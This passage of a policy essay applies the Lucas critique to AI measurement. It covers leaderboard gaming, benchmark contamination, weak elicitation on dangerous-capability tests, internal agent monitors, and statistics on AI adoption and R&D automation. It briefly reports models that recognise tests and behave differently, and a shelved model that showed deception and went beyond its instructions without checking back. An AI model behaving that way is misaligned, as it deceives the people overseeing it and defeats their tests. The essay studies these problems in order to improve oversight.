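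*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let some companies test several unnamed versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 in the first three months of the year, and academic laboratories had none.

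Private testing raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating is based on a limited number of votes and so is partly luck. To measure this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site's organisers they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The 17-point gap is within the margin of error, roughly 20 points for each score, but a company that could withdraw the first result and publish the second would still have gained four places.

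If those margins are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 10 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points above its true rating on average. Real versions also differ, so a company can gain more by choosing among them. Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference that voters noticed.

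The researchers' simulation is less useful for judging the size of the effect. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. These figures cannot both describe the same simulation, though both are gains.

This is the regressional effect that Manheim and Garrabrant described, but on Chatbot Arena the developer decides how many versions to enter, so the amount of luck in the published score depends partly on how much the developer wants a high score.

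To test how much preparation could help, Singh and colleagues also trained a model several times on a fixed budget, varying the share of training examples that came from the Arena. As the share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its performance on other tasks improved little. The experiment shows what a company could gain from such training, but not whether any company did it. Companies also had unequal access to the data. OpenAI and Google had received an estimated 20.4 and 19.2 per cent of it, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 per cent.

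Most of the researchers worked at Cohere or its research arm, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their own models less often than its competitors. They had an interest in the result, but that does not easily account for the outcome of the experiment with identical copies. A larger limitation is that the study does not cover an earlier period when developers did not care about the ratings. It shows that companies used a method that inflates scores when high scores were valuable, but not how much their behaviour changed as the ratings became more important.

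### Why OpenAI dropped its own coding test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a description and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024, and developers soon quoted their scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

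OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February. The best result had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

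OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 hard problems it chose to examine, or 59.4 per cent. In 49 of them, the checks rejected working solutions that differed in some unimportant detail. One set of checks required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem's description. In another 26, the checks covered features that the description left out. The 59.4 per cent applies only to the hard problems OpenAI examined, but the 82 flawed problems are still 16.4 per cent of the whole test. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84 per cent, and the best models were already close to that.

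The models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a later version of the software, which had introduced the option that the checks required. If earlier exposure explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the score. The effect could be smaller if some of the successes were good guesses, or larger if exposure also helped with ordinary problems.

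To find out whether other companies' models had the same advantage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

This is good evidence that models saw the answers in training, but not that developers cheated. Because the projects are public, a developer that trains on public code will pick up the answers even if it has no interest in the test. But removing them takes work and lowers a score that the company wants to advertise, so it has little commercial reason to be thorough. The Lucas critique applies only to the inflation caused by that incentive, and OpenAI's evidence does not separate it from the accidental part.

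It can also be hard to tell whether the test's scores are too high or too low, because contamination made models look better at programming than they were and faulty checks made them look worse. OpenAI's incentives were also mixed, because its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, involves tracking the same kind of ability that the company was advertising. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed" and notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the problems, in February 2026. A jump in Epoch's figures around that date could therefore come from better testing instead of better models.

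### Low scores without a false statement

A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test can get one by testing the public version of a model, which refuses dangerous requests, instead of a version without safeguards. It can also put less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. Each choice has an innocent explanation, and the developer can report both choices accurately.

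These choices also save money. Ten attempts at a test cost about ten times as much as one, so a developer that makes only one attempt saves money even if it has no duty to avoid, and even a very light duty gives it a further reason not to make more. In the compute example, by contrast, the developer had to spend more on better methods to stay below the trigger, so a sufficiently light duty would not have been worth avoiding.

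There is almost no direct public evidence, and no well-documented case, of a company deliberately weakening its elicitation to stay below a trigger. Such a case would be hard to establish because an outsider would need to test the same model with greater effort and then rule out ordinary explanations for any difference in results, such as a tight schedule or less skilful testers.

Developers have also had few legal reasons to do it so far. The European, Californian and New York rules are triggered by training compute, and most thresholds based on test results are in companies' own safety policies. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under a law that used scores directly. New York's law moves somewhat closer to that in January 2027, when it makes large developers' own safety frameworks binding.

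Some published practice counts against the suspicion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two sets of safeguards, stricter ones in Fable for the general public and looser ones in Mythos for approved users. Anthropic tested overall risk on Mythos, and it gives some outside testers versions without harmlessness training. This prevents refusals from hiding what the model can do, but the tests can still underestimate its capabilities if testers allow too little time or too few attempts.

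In the same document, Anthropic used a different kind of discretion when interpreting a result. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but a company can nearly always find a reasonable objection to a high score, because nobody can ethically test a model by letting it manipulate voters or build a weapon, and every test in these areas is therefore an imperfect substitute. The company has less reason to look for objections when the score is low.

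Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so a score can be misleading even when the developer has made every effort to measure accurately.

### When a bad result changed the product

Consequences can also make a developer build or release something safer, which is what regulation is for. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI acted on bad results from alignment tests, not capability evaluations, but a developer has the same commercial reason to want good results on either.

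OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company announced it the day before a major developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expects sceptics to call the decision a publicity stunt, but points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He credits the company but still thinks it reckless to leave such a decision to a private business with strong reasons to release its best model.

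OpenAI had also volunteered an unwelcome capability result a month earlier, in August, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety policy. A company determined to keep its scores below a threshold would be unlikely to announce such evidence.

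According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the shelved one while working on its failings. Repairing the model is sensible, but repeated testing creates the same problem as private versions on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model one time in ten. If a developer tests five equally unsafe versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 41 per cent. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intends to rely on luck, but outsiders who see only the successful result need to know how many versions failed first to judge it.

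Anthropic has applied safeguards before deciding that its test results required them. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on the important tests, and Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, so it introduced the protections as a precaution. Anthropic says they include filters that monitor conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

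The wording of Anthropic's policy reduces the incentive to test weakly. An ordinary trigger leaves a developer free to carry on after an uninformative test, but under Anthropic's wording such a test leads to stronger protections, so the developer has a reason to find out more. Some incentive remains, because a poor test might still produce a score low enough to look clearly safe.

The company has since made similar decisions about biology. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between the two but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty,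 and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that November's public model still has strong biological safeguards.

These safeguards block some legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic could make this change without reconsidering any test result because it writes both its safeguards and its thresholds.

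If a law fixed the safeguards, a company could no longer relax them when they became too burdensome, so it would have a stronger reason to keep its score below the threshold. The decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that developers sometimes accept a real loss after an unwelcome result. They are weaker evidence of how developers would report scores that trigger legal requirements, because both companies controlled the response and outsiders mostly hear about the results that companies choose to publish.

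### Asking developers to justify their tests

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind each evaluation. The two researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Developers commonly infer that a model is safe if testers fail to make it perform a set of substitute tasks. This inference needs at least three assumptions:

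- the testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm
- a model that fails the substitute tasks would also fail the dangerous ones
- the testers have brought out the model's full ability

Barnett and Thiergart list seven more for predictions about future models. Some of these concern early warning signs. For example, if a developer plans to stop when a model shows a "precursor" ability, that ability must appear long enough before the dangerous one for someone to notice. Outside experts would review the developer's justifications. If the experts found them inadequate, or if the tests revealed unacceptable danger, development would have to stop.

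The proposal would help most with weak elicitation. In the earlier example, the second developer would have to explain why one attempt at each problem was enough. A reviewer could ask for the result with two attempts, and the score would rise from 40 to 64. The developer could still choose a weak test, but it would have to defend a specific claim that an expert might reject.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers worried about misuse by criminals may be able to justify their elicitation by giving testers much better access than the public has, including versions without safety training. When the worry is a model that causes harm on its own, testers need to know the limit of what it can do, and there is no accepted way to show that they have reached it. A strict regulator applying the proposal today might therefore have to halt much of the most advanced development. Barnett and Thiergart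 accept this, and would not allow work on high-risk systems to continue unless the assumptions were very likely to hold.

A penalty that severe would put pressure on the review. A developer facing a halt has a strong incentive to hire persuasive experts, favour lenient reviewers and argue that existing evidence is good enough. A regulator reluctant to stop a large industry may start to accept weak justifications. The standard for an adequate justification could then weaken, much as a score can lose its meaning, and the change would be harder to notice because nobody can plot the standard on a chart.

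The list of ten assumptions also omits one about the developer's incentives, that it would have run the test in the same way if nothing depended on the result. A regulator could cover this by asking how many versions the developer tested, which results it left out and whether it used a different set-up for the scores in its advertising. The second developer would find it hard to defend allowing only one attempt on a hacking test if it routinely allowed ten on a coding test.

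Early-warning assumptions need particular care because the order in which abilities appear may depend on the rules. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. That order seems to follow from the task itself and should survive a change of policy. Other sequences may depend on what developers put in their training data. If a precursor ability in biology triggers a halt, a developer might remove the material that teaches it and keep the material that teaches later steps. The next model could then acquire the dangerous ability without showing the warning that appeared in every earlier model.

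### What an index averages out

A capability index offers some protection against manipulation because it draws on many tests. If a developer trains heavily for one test, the others keep the estimate closer to the model's true capability. They help less if the distortion affects all the tests.

Suppose an index uses ten equally difficult tests, and a model should score 50 per cent on each. With *a* set to 1 and *D* to 0, the formula used earlier gives an ability *C* of 0. If the developer raises the model's score on one test to 90 per cent, the average rises to 54 per cent and the estimate of *C* becomes 0.16. The manipulated test alone would have given an estimate of 2.2.

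Now suppose the developer leaves every test alone but puts less effort into elicitation, so that all ten scores fall to 40 per cent. The estimate drops to −0.41. A modest change on every test has moved the index more than twice as far as a very large change on one. Adding more tests makes the first problem smaller but does nothing about the second:

| What the developer does | Estimated ability with 10 tests | Estimated ability with 100 tests |
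|---|---|---|
| Reports undistorted scores | 0 | 0 |
| Raises one score from 50 to 90 per cent | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Lowers every score from 50 to 40 per cent | −0.41 | −0.41 |

The common distortion is also invisible in the data. If weak elicitation lowers a model's effective ability by the same amount on every test, the formula fits the lower scores perfectly, and the statistician concludes that the model is less capable. If all developers weaken their elicitation at once, the index will show slower progress across the industry, and only an abrupt change would leave a noticeable break in the trend.

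An index is hardest to manipulate when its tests serve different purposes, so that a developer has no reason to raise or lower all the scores together. If a high index score triggered a duty, the developer would have a reason to score low on every test, including coding tests on which it had always tried to score high. Customers would still give it a reason to score high, but only on the tests whose results they see. Secret or rotating questions would make it harder to practise for a high score, but would not stop a developer from deliberately scoring low. To detect that, the regulator would need someone with nothing to gain from a low score to test the same model.

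## What happens to statistics on AI adoption and on AI use inside the labs?

Governments collect statistics on AI adoption to track how many firms use AI and for what, how it affects jobs, and how quickly weaker developers gain abilities that only the leaders had. Most of these figures come from businesses that use AI, which have less at stake than developers until an answer could embarrass them or bring them new duties. Figures on how AI companies use AI in their own research are newer, and almost all of them come from the companies themselves.

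### The Census Bureau's survey

The main American source on AI adoption is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Until October 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. In November 2025, it began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

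Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent of businesses reported using AI, and 20 to 23 per cent expected to use it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* gives the bureau's survey figures for 9 August 2026 as roughly a fifth of the smallest employers and more than a third of the largest. Because large firms use AI more, the adoption rate is higher when firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a supplement to the same survey, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent applied it to three or fewer business functions.

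The new wording almost doubled reported use, according to TechInformed, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. An official who joined the two series would wrongly conclude that AI use among American businesses had almost doubled in a few weeks. The break came from the survey question rather than from a change in what firms did, so the Lucas critique does not apply to it. Economists at the St. Louis Fed likewise attribute most of the disagreement between adoption surveys to measurement.

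Firms have few reasons to lie to the Census Bureau. Federal law requires the Bureau to keep each firm's answers confidential and use them only for statistics, so reporting AI use creates no obligations or publicity for the firm. The question about plans offers a rough check on the answers. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that at the start of 2025 around 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use was in line with this by the end of June. The match could be luck, and TechInformed describes earlier periods when adoption ran below or above expectations. Still, nothing in the record suggests that firms systematically distort their answers.

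Developers hold much more detailed data on what people do with AI. Anthropic, for example, reports that in November 2025 the ten most common tasks made up 24 per cent of use on its Claude.ai website and 32 per cent of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to its models. Such data cover only one company's customers, and they can shift when the company changes its prices or products, even if the wider economy stays the same. The company also decides what to publish. If a government attached duties to, say, the share of use that replaces human work, the company would have a reason to define its categories differently.

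### New York's layoff notices

New York asks a question about jobs that is much less comfortable for employers to answer. The state's WARN Act requires them to notify the state at least 90 days before a mass layoff or plant closure. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the job cuts. Employers that tick it then name the technology, such as AI or robots, in a second menu, according to Entrepreneur.

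More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in New York in a little over a year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, published on 3 December 2026, Giella (2026) still reported no New York notice citing AI, but did not give the end date of the count. She suggests that either AI is not driving layoffs or employers are not reporting the reason accurately.

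The count of zero alone cannot show whether technology was rarely a cause or employers rarely admitted it, because the count depends on the product of two unknowns: the share of employers for which technology was a cause, and the share of those that admit it. Suppose the 160 cases are independent. If technology was a cause for 5 per cent of employers and all of them answered honestly, the chance that none would tick the box is about 1 in 3,700. If technology was a cause for only 1 per cent and all of them answered honestly, the chance is one in five. If it was a cause for 5 per cent but only a quarter of those employers admitted it, the chance is 13 per cent.

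Giella reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts in 2026 that employers attributed to AI, 21 per cent of all cuts, up from 54,694 by the same point in 2025. These figures make it seem doubtful that the true New York share is near zero, but they are not directly comparable with the notices. They count jobs, so a few very large layoffs can dominate them, and they cover the whole country and mostly a later period. Employers may also exaggerate AI's role in public, because citing AI lets them present cuts to investors as a plan rather than a sign of trouble such as weak sales.

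In a state filing, employers have the opposite incentive. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes its chief executive, Sarah Rodehorst, on the "real reputational risk" of explicitly blaming a layoff on AI. The company also calls the checkbox the first official effort to track, and potentially regulate, AI's effect on the labour market. An employer that agrees may worry about how its answers will be used under a later law. Leaving the box unticked is also easy to defend, because most layoffs have several causes. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

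Still, AI probably caused few of these layoffs. Most adopters use it for only a few functions, and a firm that needs fewer people can stop replacing those who leave, which requires no notice. But the box covers every kind of automation, including the warehouse robots and self-service tills that have been replacing workers for years. It is hard to believe that technology contributed to none of the layoffs at more than 160 companies. It therefore seems very likely that some employers failed to report automation that contributed to their layoffs, though nobody knows how many of them would have named AI.

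Other states are about to try stronger versions. Connecticut's requirement took effect in October 2026. California's SB 951, signed on 30 September, will require employers from July 2027 to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and the state will publish quarterly totals. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the existing penalties and 60-day notice period unchanged. New York's legislature has passed a bill that may require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August, the bill's supporters were still urging the governor to sign it.

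A stricter disclosure duty should make notices more honest, but it may also reduce their number. An employer that dislikes the disclosure can shrink its workforce gradually, so that no layoff is large enough to require a notice. Officials would then see little AI-related job loss in the filings even as employment fell. Checking the filings would not reveal the missing losses, because every filing would be true.

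### Anthropic's three measurements

Inside AI companies, the important question is how much of the work of building the next model is already done by AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores may not reflect real automation or show whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety. They propose measures that only the companies can supply, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff.

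Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. The publication covers the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 gives details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

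To measure AI's share of the research, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). In August no category reached AL5, but Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent.

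The rise is too large to be only a grading error, but AI's share of work is hard to interpret. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls such fractions relatively useless, because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a month by hand, then gets agents that run another 300, which nobody would have thought worth the trouble before. AI's share goes from zero to 75 per cent even if the extra experiments teach the team almost nothing. Measures of code output have the same problem. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. He still infers that, if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

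As part of its oversight, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. A monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. Other monitors examine finished work and flag around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient. Anthropic currently has little reason to prefer a lenient monitor, because it would put the company's own systems at risk. But if a regulator set a maximum blocking rate, the easiest way to meet it would be to relax the monitor.

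The compute figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July. Anthropic warns that safety research generally needs less computation than training leading models, so its share of compute understates the effort. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and said it could be a critical lever in a future slowdown. It is easier for an inspector to verify how many chips ran than what they were used for. Suppose a company reports using 10 per cent of its compute on safety, and another 5 per cent goes to projects it could reasonably label as safety but currently doesn't, such as training models to follow instructions more reliably. Relabelling those projects would raise the safety share from 10 to 15 per cent with no change in how the chips were used.

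Anthropic says of its own figures that it "would expect these numbers to shift" if companies coordinated on pacing, which is close to Lucas's point. Anthropic leaves open how much of the shift would be real. Under an agreement, a company might actually give AI less of the research and move chips to safety work, which would be the agreement's purpose, but it might also regroup its tasks and relabel its chips. September's figures come from a period without an agreement, so they are a useful baseline. They are not entirely neutral, because Anthropic published them in support of a call to slow down, and a rapid rise in automation strengthens that call.

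### METR's assessment of acceleration

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data and held around fifteen interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

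The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

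Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If that is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. All of this could happen without anyone adapting to a rule. But if the acceleration is real and spreads, a regulator that used to update its curves once a year will need to update them every six months, and it will have less stable data for detecting any adaptation.

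The public can check only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could accelerate other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that material was redacted, and describe in general terms what was missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, particularly regrets losing METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and suggests that Congress demand the full report.

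Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a competitor would want evidence about what makes research faster. But Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting any unwelcome finding. As long as no duty depends on the pace of research, it has little to gain from hiding an acceleration that its chief executive talks about in public. If a doubled pace triggered a compulsory pause, Anthropic would have a second motive for redacting the same pages, and a reader could not tell which motive explained the redactions.

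Anthropic's earlier public risk report, for August, shows how much can depend on wording. It put the speed-up that its researchers got from AI at less than double. METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher than that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty.

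METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for acceleration, so an estimate just under a round number resembles bunching. However, one number is not evidence of bunching, and Anthropic did show METR the less reassuring version.

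Surveys of a company's own staff are a weaker substitute for this kind of access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample and its framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

### Models that stay inside the company

An agency that tests only released models sees each one late. A constant delay does little harm, because the agency still measures the pace of progress correctly. For instance, the 30 days of government access in the federal pre-release framework could put the public record about a month further behind, but would not keep adding to the delay. A growing delay is much worse because it makes progress look slower than it is.

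Suppose a developer's best model used to gain one point a month on a capability index, and the developer released each model two months after finishing it. In month 0, its research doubles in speed, so its best model starts gaining two points a month. From then on, the developer also lengthens the release delay by half a month every month.

| Month | Best internal model | Delay before release (months) | Best released model |
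|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| 4 | 108 | 4 | 100 |
| 8 | 116 | 6 | 104 |
| 12 | 124 | 8 | 108 |

Over the year, the released models gain 10 points instead of the 12 they would have gained at the old pace and with the old delay. The internal models gain 24. An agency that tested every released model perfectly would report a mild slowdown even though progress had doubled.

The numbers are invented and the final delay is long, but a milder version of the problem has already appeared. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument fails once unreleased models are included, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR's regular update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*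 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers only public models. Lorica notes that even in its work at Anthropic, METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased ones.

Developers hold models back for ordinary reasons. A model may be too expensive to serve to millions of people, or it may fail a safety test, as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did. Rules that apply only on release give developers another reason to wait. A company can use an unreleased model for its own research, which may be the model's most valuable use, before those rules apply or public testing begins. New York partly closes this gap by requiring summaries of the risks from internal use, but the companies write these themselves.

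Later release also distorts estimates of how fast capabilities reach weaker developers. Analysts usually measure this as the time between a leading model's release and the release of the first cheaper or openly downloadable model that matches it. Suppose a leading developer finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a weaker developer matches it in November. The measured lag is eight months, but the true lag, counted from when the leader finished the model, is ten. If the leader instead waits until July to release it, the weaker developer cannot learn from the model's outputs until then and does not catch up until the following January. The true lag grows to twelve months, but the measured lag falls to six, and a government would wrongly conclude that capabilities were spreading faster.

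Estimates of computing power offer a second way to study the same question without relying on release dates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Other organisations therefore had plenty of chips, though these were spread among many owners. If methods become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about fifteen months, provided it learned the new methods. Epoch AI expects that the leaders may hold a much larger share of compute within a few years, which would slow the spread of capabilities for reasons unrelated to regulation. The spread would also slow if companies kept their methods secret from competitors or from the readers of an outside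 assessment.

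## How large is the effect in practice, and how could it be detected?

For decades, economists have looked for the effect Lucas described, and most of their studies found little sign of it. But their tests were weak, and many of the policy changes they studied were too small to alter people's behaviour much. AI regulators face both problems with far less data. They may learn more by looking at what developers do close to the thresholds that trigger regulation. Researchers have used this approach to measure how companies adapted to French employment law and Japanese car standards.

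### Economists' search for the effect

To test the critique, an economist needs a change in policy and a relationship measured before and after it. For example, the economist can fit one equation for how the central bank sets the interest rate and another for how much money households and firms hold at each rate. If the central bank's equation changes and the money equation stays the same, people did not adapt enough to matter. If both change at about the same time, the critique is a possible explanation. If the central bank's equation never changed, a stable money equation is not evidence either way, because people had nothing new to adapt to.

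Carlo Favero and David Hendry reviewed this strategy in 1992, applied it to American money demand, and found that the critique did not apply to their model. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined the evidence in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay. Virtually none of it supported the critique, and neither did their own example, British money demand. An article can cite Lucas without testing his argument, so the survey is better evidence that economists had accepted the critique without checking it than that the effect is small.

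*An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) statistically combined the published results. Some studies seemed to support Lucas, but that support disappeared once the analysis discounted models with questionable specifications.

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, attributes the occasional breakdown of economic models to large, unexpected shifts in the fixed parts of their equations, such as the constant. A better training algorithm would shift a regulator's curve relating compute to capability in much the same way.

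### Weak tests or a small effect

A test can miss an effect that exists. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by simulating an economy in which people adapt to policy and running the test on the simulated data. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, did this with a model in which the critique mattered a good deal, and the standard test could not detect it in samples of the size economists usually have.

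Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, thought Lindé's simulated economy was unrealistic and built one that fitted American data better. In his simulation, the central bank followed one rule for 120 quarters and another for the next 120, and the rules differed by about as much as the Federal Reserve's behaviour had changed historically. By one set of estimates, the Fed raised interest rates by about 0.8 points for each point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by about 1.5 points later. Everyone in the simulation recognised the new rule at once and believed it, which should have made the effect easier to find.

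Rudebusch set his test to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. In the typical case, it flagged a change in 6 per cent of his simulated samples, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. The main reason was that the equations differed very little between the two rules, as he found by comparing them directly.

He gives two reasons why a relationship can look stable after a policy change. The change may be small, or the relationship may depend only weakly on the policy. One version of his model shows how weak that dependence can be. With moderately forward-looking households and firms, a one-point rise in the interest rate changes output in the next period by

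−0.05 / (0.905 + 0.05*g*)

where *g* is how strongly the central bank responds to output. If the bank doubles *g* from 0.5 to 1, the effect goes from −0.0538 to −0.0524, a change of less than 3 per cent. If people look ahead much more than the evidence suggests they do, the formula becomes −0.01 / (0.24 + 0.09*g*), and the same doubling changes the effect by 14 per cent.

Rudebusch's results were most sensitive to how much the interest rate affects spending. When he doubled that effect in the theoretical model, some of the changes in the equations nearly doubled.

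*The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) replied that the tests were at fault. The usual test fits one equation to the whole period and then a separate equation to each half. Separate equations always fit at least as well, so the economist concludes that the relationship changed only if they fit better by more than chance would explain. But this comparison assumes that the data are equally noisy in both halves. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, a stricter monetary policy also made the economy calmer, and the typical error in the inflation equation fell from 1.55 to 0.65. Ignoring this drop in noise made the change in the relationship much harder to detect.

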